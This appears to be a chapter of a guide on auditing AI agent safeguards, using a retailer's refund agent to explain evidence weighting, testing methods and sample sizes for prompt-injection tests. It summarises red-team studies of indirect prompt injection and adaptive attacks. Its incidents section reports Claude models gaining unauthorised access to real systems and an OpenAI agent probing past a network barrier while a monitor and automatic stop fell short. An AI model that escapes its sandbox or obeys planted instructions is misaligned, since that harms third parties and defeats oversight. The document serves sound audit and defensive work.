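An auditor can use an assurance case before testing to work out what evidence to collect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, recommends a similar order for *misuse safeguards*, the measures that stop people from getting harmful help from a model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI recommends that third parties gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

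*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), co-written with AISI staff, describes a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the developer's AI assistant, with safeguards in place, does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The developer pays a red team to get around the safeguards and measures how long this takes. It then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up and how much risk remains.

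The red team's result supports the main claim only if several narrower claims also hold, and each needs its own evidence. Four of them apply, with small changes, to the retailer's claim that instructions planted in support tickets do not lead the agent to pay refunds:

| Claim in the misuse example | Equivalent for the support agent | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | The 300 planted instructions represent what a fraudster would write | A comparison with real tickets and known refund frauds |
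| The safeguards under test are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones | The test copy's defences are no stronger than the live agent's | A comparison of both sets of prompts, filters and permissions |
| Red-team members are, on average, more competent than the assumed attackers, with competitive resources and good incentives | The testers are at least as capable as someone who can file tickets for several weeks | A record of the testers' experience, hours and methods |
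| The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment | The agent does not treat test tickets differently from real ones | Replies from both copies to the same ordinary questions |

Without this breakdown, the auditor might spend the whole budget on running 300 instructions and have no evidence that the test copy matched the live agent. The result could be accurate and still fail to support the claim. The breakdown also helps the auditor decide where more work would be useful. If the doubt is about the copy's settings, running another 300 instructions would not resolve it.

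Clymer and colleagues add that, because attackers keep looking for new methods after release, the developer must show that it would notice a rising risk and correct it before the risk crosses the threshold. They allow one month for this but call the figure an arbitrary placeholder. The retailer would likewise need evidence that someone checks for new kinds of planted instruction after the audit.

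AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contrasts such an argument with a "patchwork of disconnected evidence". But AISI presents its example as one possible approach, and because the developer in it is hypothetical, the example cannot show that the method gives correct answers for a real product. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that the field has no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

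### The refund control by Bayes' rule

The breakdown shows what kinds of evidence a claim needs, but not how much each item should change the auditor's mind. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives one way to estimate this. The auditor estimates how often an item would turn up if the control worked, and divides that by how often it would turn up if the control did not work. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. An item with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both cases, so it should not change the auditor's mind.

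Take the control "no refund above £100 without human approval". The auditor starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the control works, and finds a written policy that requires approval. Suppose that 95% of systems where the control works have such a policy, and so do 80% of systems where it does not. These percentages, like all the others in this example, are illustrative. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio:

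new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the control works ÷ chance if it does not)

Even odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 1.19 to 1. To convert odds to a probability, the auditor divides the first number by the sum of both, so 1.19 divided by 2.19 gives about 54%. The auditor then repeats the calculation for an export of the tool's settings showing the limit switched on and a live attempt to obtain £500 without approval, which the tool refuses.

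| Evidence | Seen if the control works | Seen if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far | Probability from this item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 54% |
| Configuration export | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 78% | 75% |
| Refused live attempt | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 97% | 91% |

The policy adds little evidence because a company can easily have one without enforcing it. A missing policy would be more informative. Under the same assumptions, 5% of working systems and 20% of broken ones lack a policy, so its absence would lower the probability that the system works from 50% to 20%.

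The live attempt has the largest likelihood ratio, but it raises the probability by only 19 percentage points, compared with 24 for the export, because the probability was already high by then. If the auditor made the live attempt first, it would raise the probability by 41 points. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to measure the weight of evidence, including the change in probability. The likelihood ratio is more useful for comparing these three items because it does not depend on the order in which the auditor collected them.

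The auditor can also remove one item of evidence at a time. The result is still about 97% without the policy and 92% without the export, but it falls to 78% without the live attempt. The conclusion therefore depends most on the live attempt, so the auditor should examine it most closely.

The refusal's weight comes mainly from the assumption that only 10% of broken controls would refuse the attempt. That is plausible if the limit is a line of code in the refund tool, but less so if it is only a sentence in the system prompt. If a broken system-prompt control refuses 70% of attempts, one refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and the final probability is 83%. More attempts would help, but the number the auditor needs requires a separate calculation.

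The 97% does not mean that the claim is supported, either. The retailer's plan requires a check of every route to a payment and three months of matching approvals, and one refused request provides neither.

### When two items count as one

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items of evidence are independent, given whether the control works. For example, it assumes that among systems with a broken control, those with a policy are no more likely to produce a reassuring export than those without one. This assumption is often false for real evidence.

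Suppose the "configuration export" is a spreadsheet that an engineer copied from the policy. It would contain the £100 limit whether or not the tool applied it. The policy and the spreadsheet should then count as one piece of evidence, and the probability with the live attempt falls from 97% to 92%. Counting copies as separate evidence can also make many weak documents look strong, which illustrates PCAOB's warning about quantity and quality. If the auditor treated ten documents as separate items, each with the policy's ratio of 1.19, the calculated probability would be 85% without any testing. If all ten repeat one policy, the correct figure is still 54%.

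Barrett and colleagues, again drawing on *Assurance 2.0*, make this point more generally. A second item of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first item alone, but expected if the claim is also true. A copied spreadsheet adds nothing because it would not surprise anyone who has read the policy.

Dependence can be harder to see when both items come from the same place. The auditor might take the export from a test copy and make the £500 attempt there too. Suppose that in 8% of systems with a broken control, the test copy applies the limit and the live tool does not. Both items would then look right in at least 8% of broken systems, rather than the 3% given by multiplying 30% by 10%. The final probability drops from about 97% to 93%, which more than doubles the remaining doubt, even though none of the percentages in the table has changed.

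Small doubts also add up when a claim depends on several parts. The refund claim requires that the limit works, that it covers every route, that the approver is a named employee, and that the approval is for that payment. If the auditor is 97% sure of each part and the parts are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 89%. Barrett and colleagues found the same effect in a seven-component fragment of a safety case. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, which they expected to be very difficult. They suggest that using several different arguments for the same claim might help.

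### Are invented numbers worth having?

The 80% is a guess, because nobody counted how many systems with a broken refund limit have a written policy. A calculation built on guesses can look much more precise than it is. Many people who work with assurance cases distrust such figures. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. According to Barrett and colleagues' account of the study, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number.

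Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Some of the methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

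Bloomfield and Rushby, whose version of *Assurance 2.0* Barrett and colleagues follow, accept part of this criticism. They think the final probabilities mean little by themselves and should be used only for comparisons, such as finding where more work would improve confidence most. The refund example supports that limited use. If the auditor starts from a 20% chance that the control works instead of 50%, the final figure is 90%, and starting from 80% gives 99%. But the live attempt is the strongest of the three items whatever the starting point. Its ratio would fall below the export's only if about a third of broken controls refused the attempt, and the auditor can argue about whether that is realistic.

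An experienced auditor might rank a live test above a policy without any arithmetic, but the numbers help when two auditors disagree, because each has to say how often the evidence would appear if the control were broken. One may think that 10% of broken controls would refuse the £500 request, while the other, who knows about the old administration page, says 40%. They can then look for the reason their estimates differ and try a refund through that page.

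The auditor should keep the calculation in the working papers and leave the 97% out of the finding, because a customer would probably take it for a measurement. The auditor can instead write that the conclusion depends mainly on one refused refund, and name the route and configuration tested.

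## What can documents show, and what takes a probe?

In the refund calculation, a refused live attempt counted for far more than a written policy or a settings export. That ranking makes sense when the question is whether the limit works today. If the question is whether it worked last February, an attempt made in June is almost no help, and the payment log is much better evidence. The auditor has to know what each kind of evidence can establish before deciding what to collect.

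### Examine, interview and test

Ross and Pillitteri divide an assessor's work into three methods. To *examine* something is to review, study, inspect or analyse it. To *interview* is to talk with individuals or groups. To *test* is to exercise a safeguard or an activity under specified conditions and compare the actual result with the expected one. Such a test is also called a *probe*. For example, the auditor writes down that the refund tool should hold a £500 request, makes the request, and checks whether the payment waits.

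An auditor can examine almost anything but can test only things that do something. Ross and Pillitteri limit testing to mechanisms, such as software safeguards, and activities, such as making backups. A refund policy is a document, so the auditor can examine it but not test it. The auditor can test the tool that is supposed to enforce the policy, or watch what staff do when an unusual request reaches the approval queue.

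*Documentary evidence* consists of the policies, designs, records, configuration exports and logs that an auditor reads. Reading any of these counts as "examine", a very broad category that also includes reading source code. For their requirement about privileged accounts, Ross and Pillitteri list the access policy, system settings and audit records as things to examine. A manager can write the policy before anyone has built the system, but an audit record exists only because somebody used an account. An auditor who reports having "examined the evidence" should therefore specify what they examined.

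Configuration exports show how engineers set a control, but not what the control does. For example, the support agent's message filter could be enabled and still miss every hostile instruction written in French. Exports are easy to mistake for test results because they come from a running system.

Other schemes divide audit methods differently. The CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium's *What qualifies as valid evidence for a CCSS requirement?* describes four methods for auditing systems that hold cryptocurrency: reviewing documents, inspecting settings, observing a process and interviewing staff. Observation is useful for manual work, such as adding a new user, although employees who know they are being watched will probably follow the procedure more carefully than usual. Interviews often reveal how staff actually work, including gaps that the documents leave out.

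The CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium considers no single method enough and treats any mismatch between the four methods as a cause for concern. Ross and Pillitteri are more permissive and set no expected number. The right number depends on the claim. Reading one document is enough to show that the retailer has defined a schedule for replacing keys, but not that it has followed it.

### Five questions about a control

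"The control works" can mean several things. In NIST's announcement of its assessment procedures, Pillitteri separates whether controls are implemented, whether they meet their stated objectives, and whether they achieve the desired outcomes. For the support agent, it helps to divide the matter into five questions:

1. **Is it required?** A policy, contract or procedure obliges the company to have the control, so the control does not depend on one engineer's good habits.
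2. **Is it well designed?** The control would prevent the harm if everything operated as intended.
3. **Is it switched on?** The control is active in the system that customers use.
4. **Did it work throughout the period?** Auditors call this *operating effectiveness*, as opposed to good design or presence on one day.
5. **Does it withstand an attacker?** The control holds when somebody is trying to get around it.

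A control can pass some of these and fail others. Suppose the £100 limit applies to each payment separately. A customer could then collect six £90 refunds for one order without any of them reaching the approval queue. The limit is switched on and working, but poorly designed. Or suppose the engineers disable the limit for a busy weekend in April and restore it on Monday. A probe in June would find the limit in place, and only records from April could show that it had been missing.

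The table sets out what each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | Method | Required? | Well designed? | Switched on? | Worked throughout the period? | Withstands an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or contract | Examine | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Design document | Examine | No | Yes, if engineers built what it describes | No | No | Suggests attacks to try |
| Source code | Examine | No | Yes | Only if it matches the running version | Only with a history of changes | May reveal a weakness |
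| Configuration export | Examine | No | Partly | Yes, on the day of the export | Only with a history of changes | No |
| Logs and approval records | Examine | No | No | Yes, if they record the control acting | Yes, as far as they are true and complete | Only for attacks that someone made |
| Interviews | Interview | Points to the policy | Explains the reasoning | Gives the staff's belief | May reveal lapses | Suggests attacks to try |
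| Probe with an ordinary request | Test | No | May expose a flaw | Yes, at that moment | No | No |
| Probe with an attack | Test | No | May expose a flaw | Yes, at that moment | No | Only for the attacks tried |

Source code is strong evidence of design because a reader can trace how the system would handle requests that nobody has tried. But many controls depend on settings stored outside the code. OWASP's *Some Guidance on the Verification Process*, archived advice for an early version of its web standard, tells reviewers to check that such a control is set up properly for the application, and not only that it works in general. The retailer's filter might be good at detecting planted instructions in any text it receives, but its settings might omit support tickets from the list of sources to screen.

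Sometimes the auditor cannot read a component's code, as with the language model the retailer rents. For components like this, OWASP advised reviewers to study the documentation and, for more thorough reviews, the security settings. These can show what the provider promises and which options the retailer chose, but little about how the model will respond to a hostile message. The auditor needs probes for that.

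Automated scanners run tests too, but a pass can mean less than it appears to. Most look for patterns that suggest a known kind of flaw and do not usually confirm that an application is correct throughout. OWASP accepted a clean scan for the lowest level of its old scheme, provided the report explained what the tool looked for. That explanation is still worth including, because a clean scan is useful only to a reader who knows what the scanner could have found.

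Guidance for AI audits often mixes these kinds of evidence in one list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build products on AI models. To check how such a company screens its inputs, the auditor looks at the documented process, the technical filters, red-team reports and how the company monitors the filters' effectiveness. These steps relate to most of the five questions. But the auditor can complete the red-team step by reading a report of someone else's attacks, perhaps on an older version. A finding should state whether the auditor attacked the filter or relied on such a report.

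### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Accountants have long distinguished whether a control exists on a given day from whether it works over time. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A *Type 1* report gives the accountant's conclusion on whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A *Type 2* report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and their results.

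Suppose an outside company hosts the retailer's document store and offers a Type 1 report dated 31 March. The retailer's auditor can use it as evidence on the second and third questions for that day. The report would still be correct if the host switched off a control on 1 April. A Type 2 report for the twelve months to 31 March is also evidence on the fourth question, but it doesn't cover April either.

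The auditor should read the results of the accountant's tests, because a Type 2 report can list controls that sometimes failed. The auditor should also check the report's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check whether a SOC 2 or similar report covered risks specific to AI. A report on the host's data centre might cover locked doors, staff accounts and backups, but not the access rules that each customer sets for itself. If the retailer sets those rules badly, one shopper could read another's tickets even though the host's report is accurate.

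Neither type requires the accountant to attack the system, so a clean report of either type leaves the fifth question largely open.

### What one success proves

One unapproved £500 refund disproves the claim that the tool never pays such refunds, even if the tool refused a thousand earlier requests. Failed attacks don't prove the claim, but they limit how often the control is likely to fail under attacks of the same kind. The rarer the failure the auditor has to rule out, the more failed attacks are needed.

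A successful attack shows that the control failed only if the auditor confirms that the request reached the system named in the claim, that the £500 left the account, and that nobody had approved it. An employee working quickly through the approval queue might have released the payment without telling the auditor, in which case the control worked. An auditor should look for such explanations before reporting a failure, and keep the request, the response and the payment record so that the company can check them.

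Documents can also refute a claim in this way. One genuine log entry for an unapproved £240 refund is enough, even if the auditor never manages to reproduce it. The wording of the claim matters more than the source of the counterexample. If the retailer claims only that its filter blocks at least 95% of known attack texts, one text that gets through is consistent with the claim. One successful handover proves that the agent can hand a conversation to a human, but showing that it always does so when a customer asks would take much more evidence.

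An auditor can conclude more from failed attacks when there is good reason to expect untested cases to behave the same way. A limit written in code gives such a reason, because the same comparison blocks a request for £500 and one for £600. If the limit is written in the system prompt, the model might refuse £500 for a kettle but agree to £600 for a cooker after hearing a long, sad story.

A probe also covers only one moment and one configuration, whereas records can cover a whole year and every customer, including situations an auditor would not think to test. But records help only as far as they are true and complete. If the refund tool writes "approved" in the log by default, the log will show every refund as approved whether or not anyone approved it. Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. Three months without an unapproved refund could mean that the control stopped every attempt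 or that nobody tried.

### Keeping customers' tickets apart

The support agent's document store is an example of how an auditor can combine these kinds of evidence. Support tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, so one customer must not see another's. The auditor states this as a claim that when a signed-in customer uses the agent, the store returns only that customer's tickets. The figures and faults in this example are illustrative.

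The auditor starts with the access policy, which allows customers to receive manuals, help articles and their own tickets. The policy gives the auditor a rule to check the system against and shows that the company meant to keep customers from seeing each other's tickets.

The auditor next reviews the database settings. An export from 2 June contains a rule that returns a ticket only if its account number matches the customer's. The auditor also reads the code to find out where the customer's number comes from, because the settings could be identical whether the website or the language model supplies it. If the website takes the number from the login, nothing the customer types can change it. If the language model fills it in, a persuasive message might lead the model to enter somebody else's number.

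The query logs cover about 90,000 conversations over three months. For each search, they record the account that made it and the tickets the store returned. The auditor looks up the owner of each returned ticket in the original ticketing system, because the labels in the store may be wrong. A ticket labeled with the wrong account number would match the wrong customer, and a check using the store's own labels would not catch the mistake.

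Then the auditor runs a probe with two test accounts, so that no real customer's data is at risk:

1. As the first test customer, the auditor files a ticket containing an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "the heron-blue toaster".
2. The auditor asks the agent about the toaster from the same account and confirms that it finds the ticket. Otherwise a later refusal might only mean that the ticket had not reached the store yet.
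3. The auditor signs in as the second test customer and asks about the toaster, first plainly and then in several other ways.
4. The auditor checks both the agent's reply and the passages that the store returned. The model might receive the other customer's ticket and simply not mention it.

If the phrase appears in the second customer's conversation, and that customer did not supply it, the ticket has crossed between accounts. Each item of evidence could look fine by itself and still fail to reveal a serious fault.

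| Evidence | What it establishes | A fault it would miss alone | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access policy | The company requires separation | Nobody has created the database rule | The settings or the probe |
| Database settings | The rule was on when the engineer made the export | The agent connects through an administrator's account, which the rule exempts | The probe |
| Query logs | Which tickets the store returned, and to whom, for three months | A nightly job copies ticket text into a second collection, where the company does not log searches | The probe, if the auditor repeats it the next day |
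| Request by a test customer | The planted ticket stayed private in the attempts made | 300 tickets from an older system have no account number, so the store treats them as shared | The logs, compared with the original ticketing system |

A probe is poorly suited to finding the last fault. The auditor's planted ticket is new and correctly labelled, so repeating the request would keep giving a reassuring result. The logs can reveal the old tickets because customers have been asking questions for three months, and some of those questions happened to match. If none had, the logs would show no problem either, but the auditor could still find it by examining the tickets and counting those with no account number.

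The code also affects how the auditor should use the remaining time. If the login supplies the account number and the database applies the rule before any passage reaches the model, rewording the question should make little difference, because the model cannot reveal text it never received. The auditor's time is then better spent looking for other routes to the tickets. If the only protection is an instruction telling the model to keep other customers' tickets private, the wording could matter a lot, and the auditor should spend far longer on attacks.

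### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, two AI developers discovered that environments they had relied on to keep models off the internet did have access to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns tests of how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environments. Neither company knew Claude had access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

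The sentence in the prompt was the weakest kind of documentary evidence because it showed only what the people running the tests believed. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet access path before the tests began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. This would have been a probe of the third question, whether the isolation was switched on. An engineer could have tried to reach a harmless outside address from each environment before giving the model its task.

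Records were useful later, when it was too late for a probe. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, which no test of the environment in July could have done. But the records had to be read in bulk, because an auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the activity, so an auditor should give little weight to a manager's statement that nobody has complained.

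OpenAI's case, in September, had a different cause, because the barrier was switched on but an agent kept looking for a way past it and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's account of the training run on 20 September, which says the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The network had blocked the agent's first, direct attempt. An auditor who had made the same simple attempt would have seen it fail too, and might have recorded the environment as isolated.

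OpenAI needed a wider search for weaknesses, covering every connection that remained open, and it later carried one out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to attack these services, nearly every service had a flaw that let the agents reach the internet to some extent. By then, OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It has since resumed training without internet access.

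The safety case's second assumption was that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. In the September run, the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit reports that an automatic stop had failed to trigger, so staff had to end the run themselves. The monitor therefore detected this attempt, but the response failed. An engineer could probably have found this problem with a drill, by making a harmless outside request and timing how long the run took to stop.

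OpenAI's later review found other cases of outside access, and the monitor had not flagged all of them as seriously as the company expected. People also misread some alerts, although the records themselves were accurate. Mediafax reports that when an agent failed to get the information it was searching for, people sometimes concluded that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services.

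Before planting 300 hostile instructions in a test copy of the support agent, the retailer's auditor similarly assumes that the copy cannot pay real refunds. Even if an engineer says so and a diagram shows no connection to the payment provider, the auditor should first request a £1 refund to a test card and check with the provider that no money has moved.

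## How many tests are enough when a control fails only sometimes?

A filter screens everything the support agent's tools return, including old tickets, for planted instructions. The retailer's audit plan calls for 300 tests, each with one planted instruction, and a test fails if the agent pays the refund the instruction asks for. An auditor judging the filter alone would count every instruction that got past it, whether or not the agent obeyed. The filter could stop 50 instructions and miss the next. Even 300 tests without a failure cannot show that it never fails, but they do put a likely upper limit on how often it fails.

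### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the screening fails on a fraction p of planted instructions, and the tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A control that fails 2% of the time would pass all 50 of 50 tests about 36% of the time, so 50 passes are poor evidence against a 2% failure rate.

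The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

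| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The retailer's 300 tests would therefore put an upper bound of just below 1% on the failure rate. An auditor who wants 1,000 tests wants a bound of about 0.3%, so the two can now debate which failure rate the company can accept.

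About one in twenty controls that fail 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests by luck, so the method detects such controls about 95% of the time. This 95% is not the probability that a particular control's true failure rate is below 1%. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also need a starting estimate, as in the Bayes calculation for the refund limit.

Some common formulas give meaningless intervals when no test fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, shrinks towards zero width as the observed failure rate approaches 0 or 1. With no failures, it runs from 0% to 0% whether the auditor ran three tests or 300.

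### When some tests fail

Under the retailer's plan, one refund traced to a planted instruction refutes the claim. A claim that failures are rare can still hold after a few failures. The auditor then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. In 300 tests, the upper bound is 1.0% with no failures, 1.6% with one and 2.6% with three. To keep the bound below 1%, the auditor needs 473 tests with one failure and 628 with two.

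Researchers often report a *Wilson interval*, which gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attacks that make models break their own rules, prefers it because it stays valid when successes are very rare or very common. If q is the observed failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

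*NetInjectBench* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for AI agents that manage computer networks. When the defence was a fixed list of allowed actions, 5% of 240 attack scenarios ended in an unsafe action, with an interval of 2.88% to 8.53%. With a stricter policy check, none did, and the upper limit was 1.58%. The zero-failure formula would give 1.24%. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Either method is defensible, but an auditor comparing two products has to use the same one for both.

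Running extra tests after a disappointing result weakens the bound. Suppose one of the first 299 tests fails, and the auditor runs 174 more without a failure. One failure in 473 tests appears to support a bound below 1%, but the auditor would also have stopped and passed the control if the first 299 tests had produced no failures. The control therefore had two chances to pass, and one that fails 1% of the time would pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. An auditor who might want a second round should fix the size and pass mark of both rounds before starting. The sampling plans in ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022) set two sample sizes for a chosen level of confidence, and ISO lists audits of internal controls among their uses.

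### Sampling the records of a routine control

The same arithmetic applies to *attribute sampling*, in which an auditor checks a random selection of records for a yes-or-no property. Suppose the company must email a customer to confirm each change of delivery address, and the agent made 4,000 changes last quarter. If the auditor picks 59 changes at random and finds a confirmation for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the changes lack one.

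Financial auditors call a missing confirmation a *deviation*. According to GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), how much to test a control depends on how risky the auditor thinks it is, what deviation rate is tolerable, and what rate the auditor expects. At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who expects to find one deviation should plan to test 93 records, compared with 59 if none are expected. An example in the manual tests 45 items. If all 45 are clean, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 6.4% at 95% confidence but just under 5% at 90%, so "we tested 45 records and found no exceptions" is hard to interpret without the confidence level.

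GAO also distinguishes sampling, which supports a conclusion about all the records, from selecting items to reach a conclusion about those items alone. An auditor might sensibly pick the 59 most suspicious address changes, but the 5% bound would not apply to the other 3,941. When there are few records, the auditor can skip the estimate and read them all, as with the retailer's 240 refunds above £100.

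Planted instructions have no equivalent of the address log, because nobody has a complete list of what a fraudster might write. The auditor therefore can't draw a random sample of them, and the 1% bound applies only to instructions like those in the test set. It is hard to judge how closely real attacks resemble those instructions.

### From a rate to an exposure

An attacker does not stop after one attempt. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

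1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. A fraud ring that files 100 doctored tickets would expect to collect about one refund. A retailer might accept that loss if each refund were £90, but it might not accept even one success that exposed a customer's address.

The claim therefore has to include the number of attempts as well as the rate. The company can judge what it is accepting from "Fewer than 1% of planted instructions lead to a refund, for an attacker who makes up to 100 attempts a month," but not from "The filter is 99% effective." The company also has to decide what counts as an attempt, because one doctored ticket might turn up in 50 customers' searches, and the attacker gets another try each time the agent reads it.

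A control that rarely fails on any one attempt can still be breached often if attackers make many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in text that 13 AI models would read. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, to 8.5% for the most vulnerable model. Even so, about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not tail off. The attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so attackers with less information would probably succeed less often.

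If the retailer wanted 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts was below 5%, the auditor would need to show a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, which would take about 5,800 tests with no successes. Reducing the number of attempts that can produce a refund would usually take less work, for example by adding a line of code that limits each customer account to one automatic refund a month.

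Repeating an attack and trying a new one test different things. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent using a Claude model from October 2024 on five kinds of malicious task. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks nearly always failed in a given setting, however often CAISI repeated them, while others soon worked.

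An auditor can estimate the effect of repeating a test from recorded results. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, takes every possible group of k recorded attempts and calculates the share with at least one success. For example, if an instruction worked in two of 25 runs, an auditor who ran it once would most likely have recorded it as harmless, but 37% of all groups of five runs would include a success.

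CAISI also recommends looking at each malicious task separately, because the average hides large differences in both success and harm. If the retailer's auditor divides 300 tests equally among paying refunds, changing addresses and revealing private data, and the control never fails, the results support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3% for each action, and of 1% only for the average across all three.

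### Tests that are too alike

The formula assumes independent tests, and test sets often contain far fewer of those than they appear to. Suppose the auditor writes 30 instructions and has a language model reword each one nine times. If the rewording never changes the outcome, the 300 tests count as only 30, and the bound after no failures is 9.5% instead of 1%. Usually, the outcomes within a group will be correlated but not identical. For n tests in groups of m, with correlation r between tests in the same group, the effective number of tests is estimated as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 300 tests count as about 107, and the bound is about 2.8%.

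Near-duplicates are easy to miss. Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks only when their text was identical. They later found that one participant had produced 63 successful attacks from a single template with minimal changes, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Their 95% interval for agents that use tools is narrow, from 4.68% to 4.96%, because it rests on so many attempts. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a different group could well produce a rate outside that range.

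Alt (2026) takes a stricter approach in *SayDo*, which tests AI models that control a simulated robot. The study has 11,480 test runs but only eleven hazardous tasks, and Alt treats the task as the unit when estimating uncertainty. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, similarly draws whole tasks at random, with all their attacks, and repeats this to measure how much the success rate varies between draws.

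Redrawing does not help when a run has no failures, because every draw then has a failure rate of zero. *Cortex* warns that a zero-width interval in this case does not show that there is no uncertainty. A cautious auditor can count each template as one test, which means writing about 300 different templates for a 1% bound. The templates can vary in the wording of the instruction, where it sits in a ticket, what it asks for, what language it uses and what the customer was asking when the agent found it.

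### Attackers who adapt

A varied test set can also contain the wrong attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. An auditor who ran them against Gemini 2.5 Pro could expect no successful attacks and would calculate an upper bound of 3.1% on the success rate. In the competition, people broke that model in 8.5% of attempts. The bound would be correct for attacks like those 95, but it wouldn't show how often people writing new attacks would succeed.

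Fixed tests fail because a real attacker can see what went wrong and change the next attempt. CAISI measured the difference with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks on one set of tasks and scored them on held-back tasks, so the attacks could not be tailored to them. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the defences were filters like the retailer's, which classify text as safe or hostile. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected group of scenarios,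 an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that the retailer's fraudster might lack. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their automated search used each filter's confidence score, whereas a customer who files tickets sees only whether a refund arrives. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for the retailer, but it is still a strong reason to doubt that success on a fixed list will carry over to an attacker who has several weeks.

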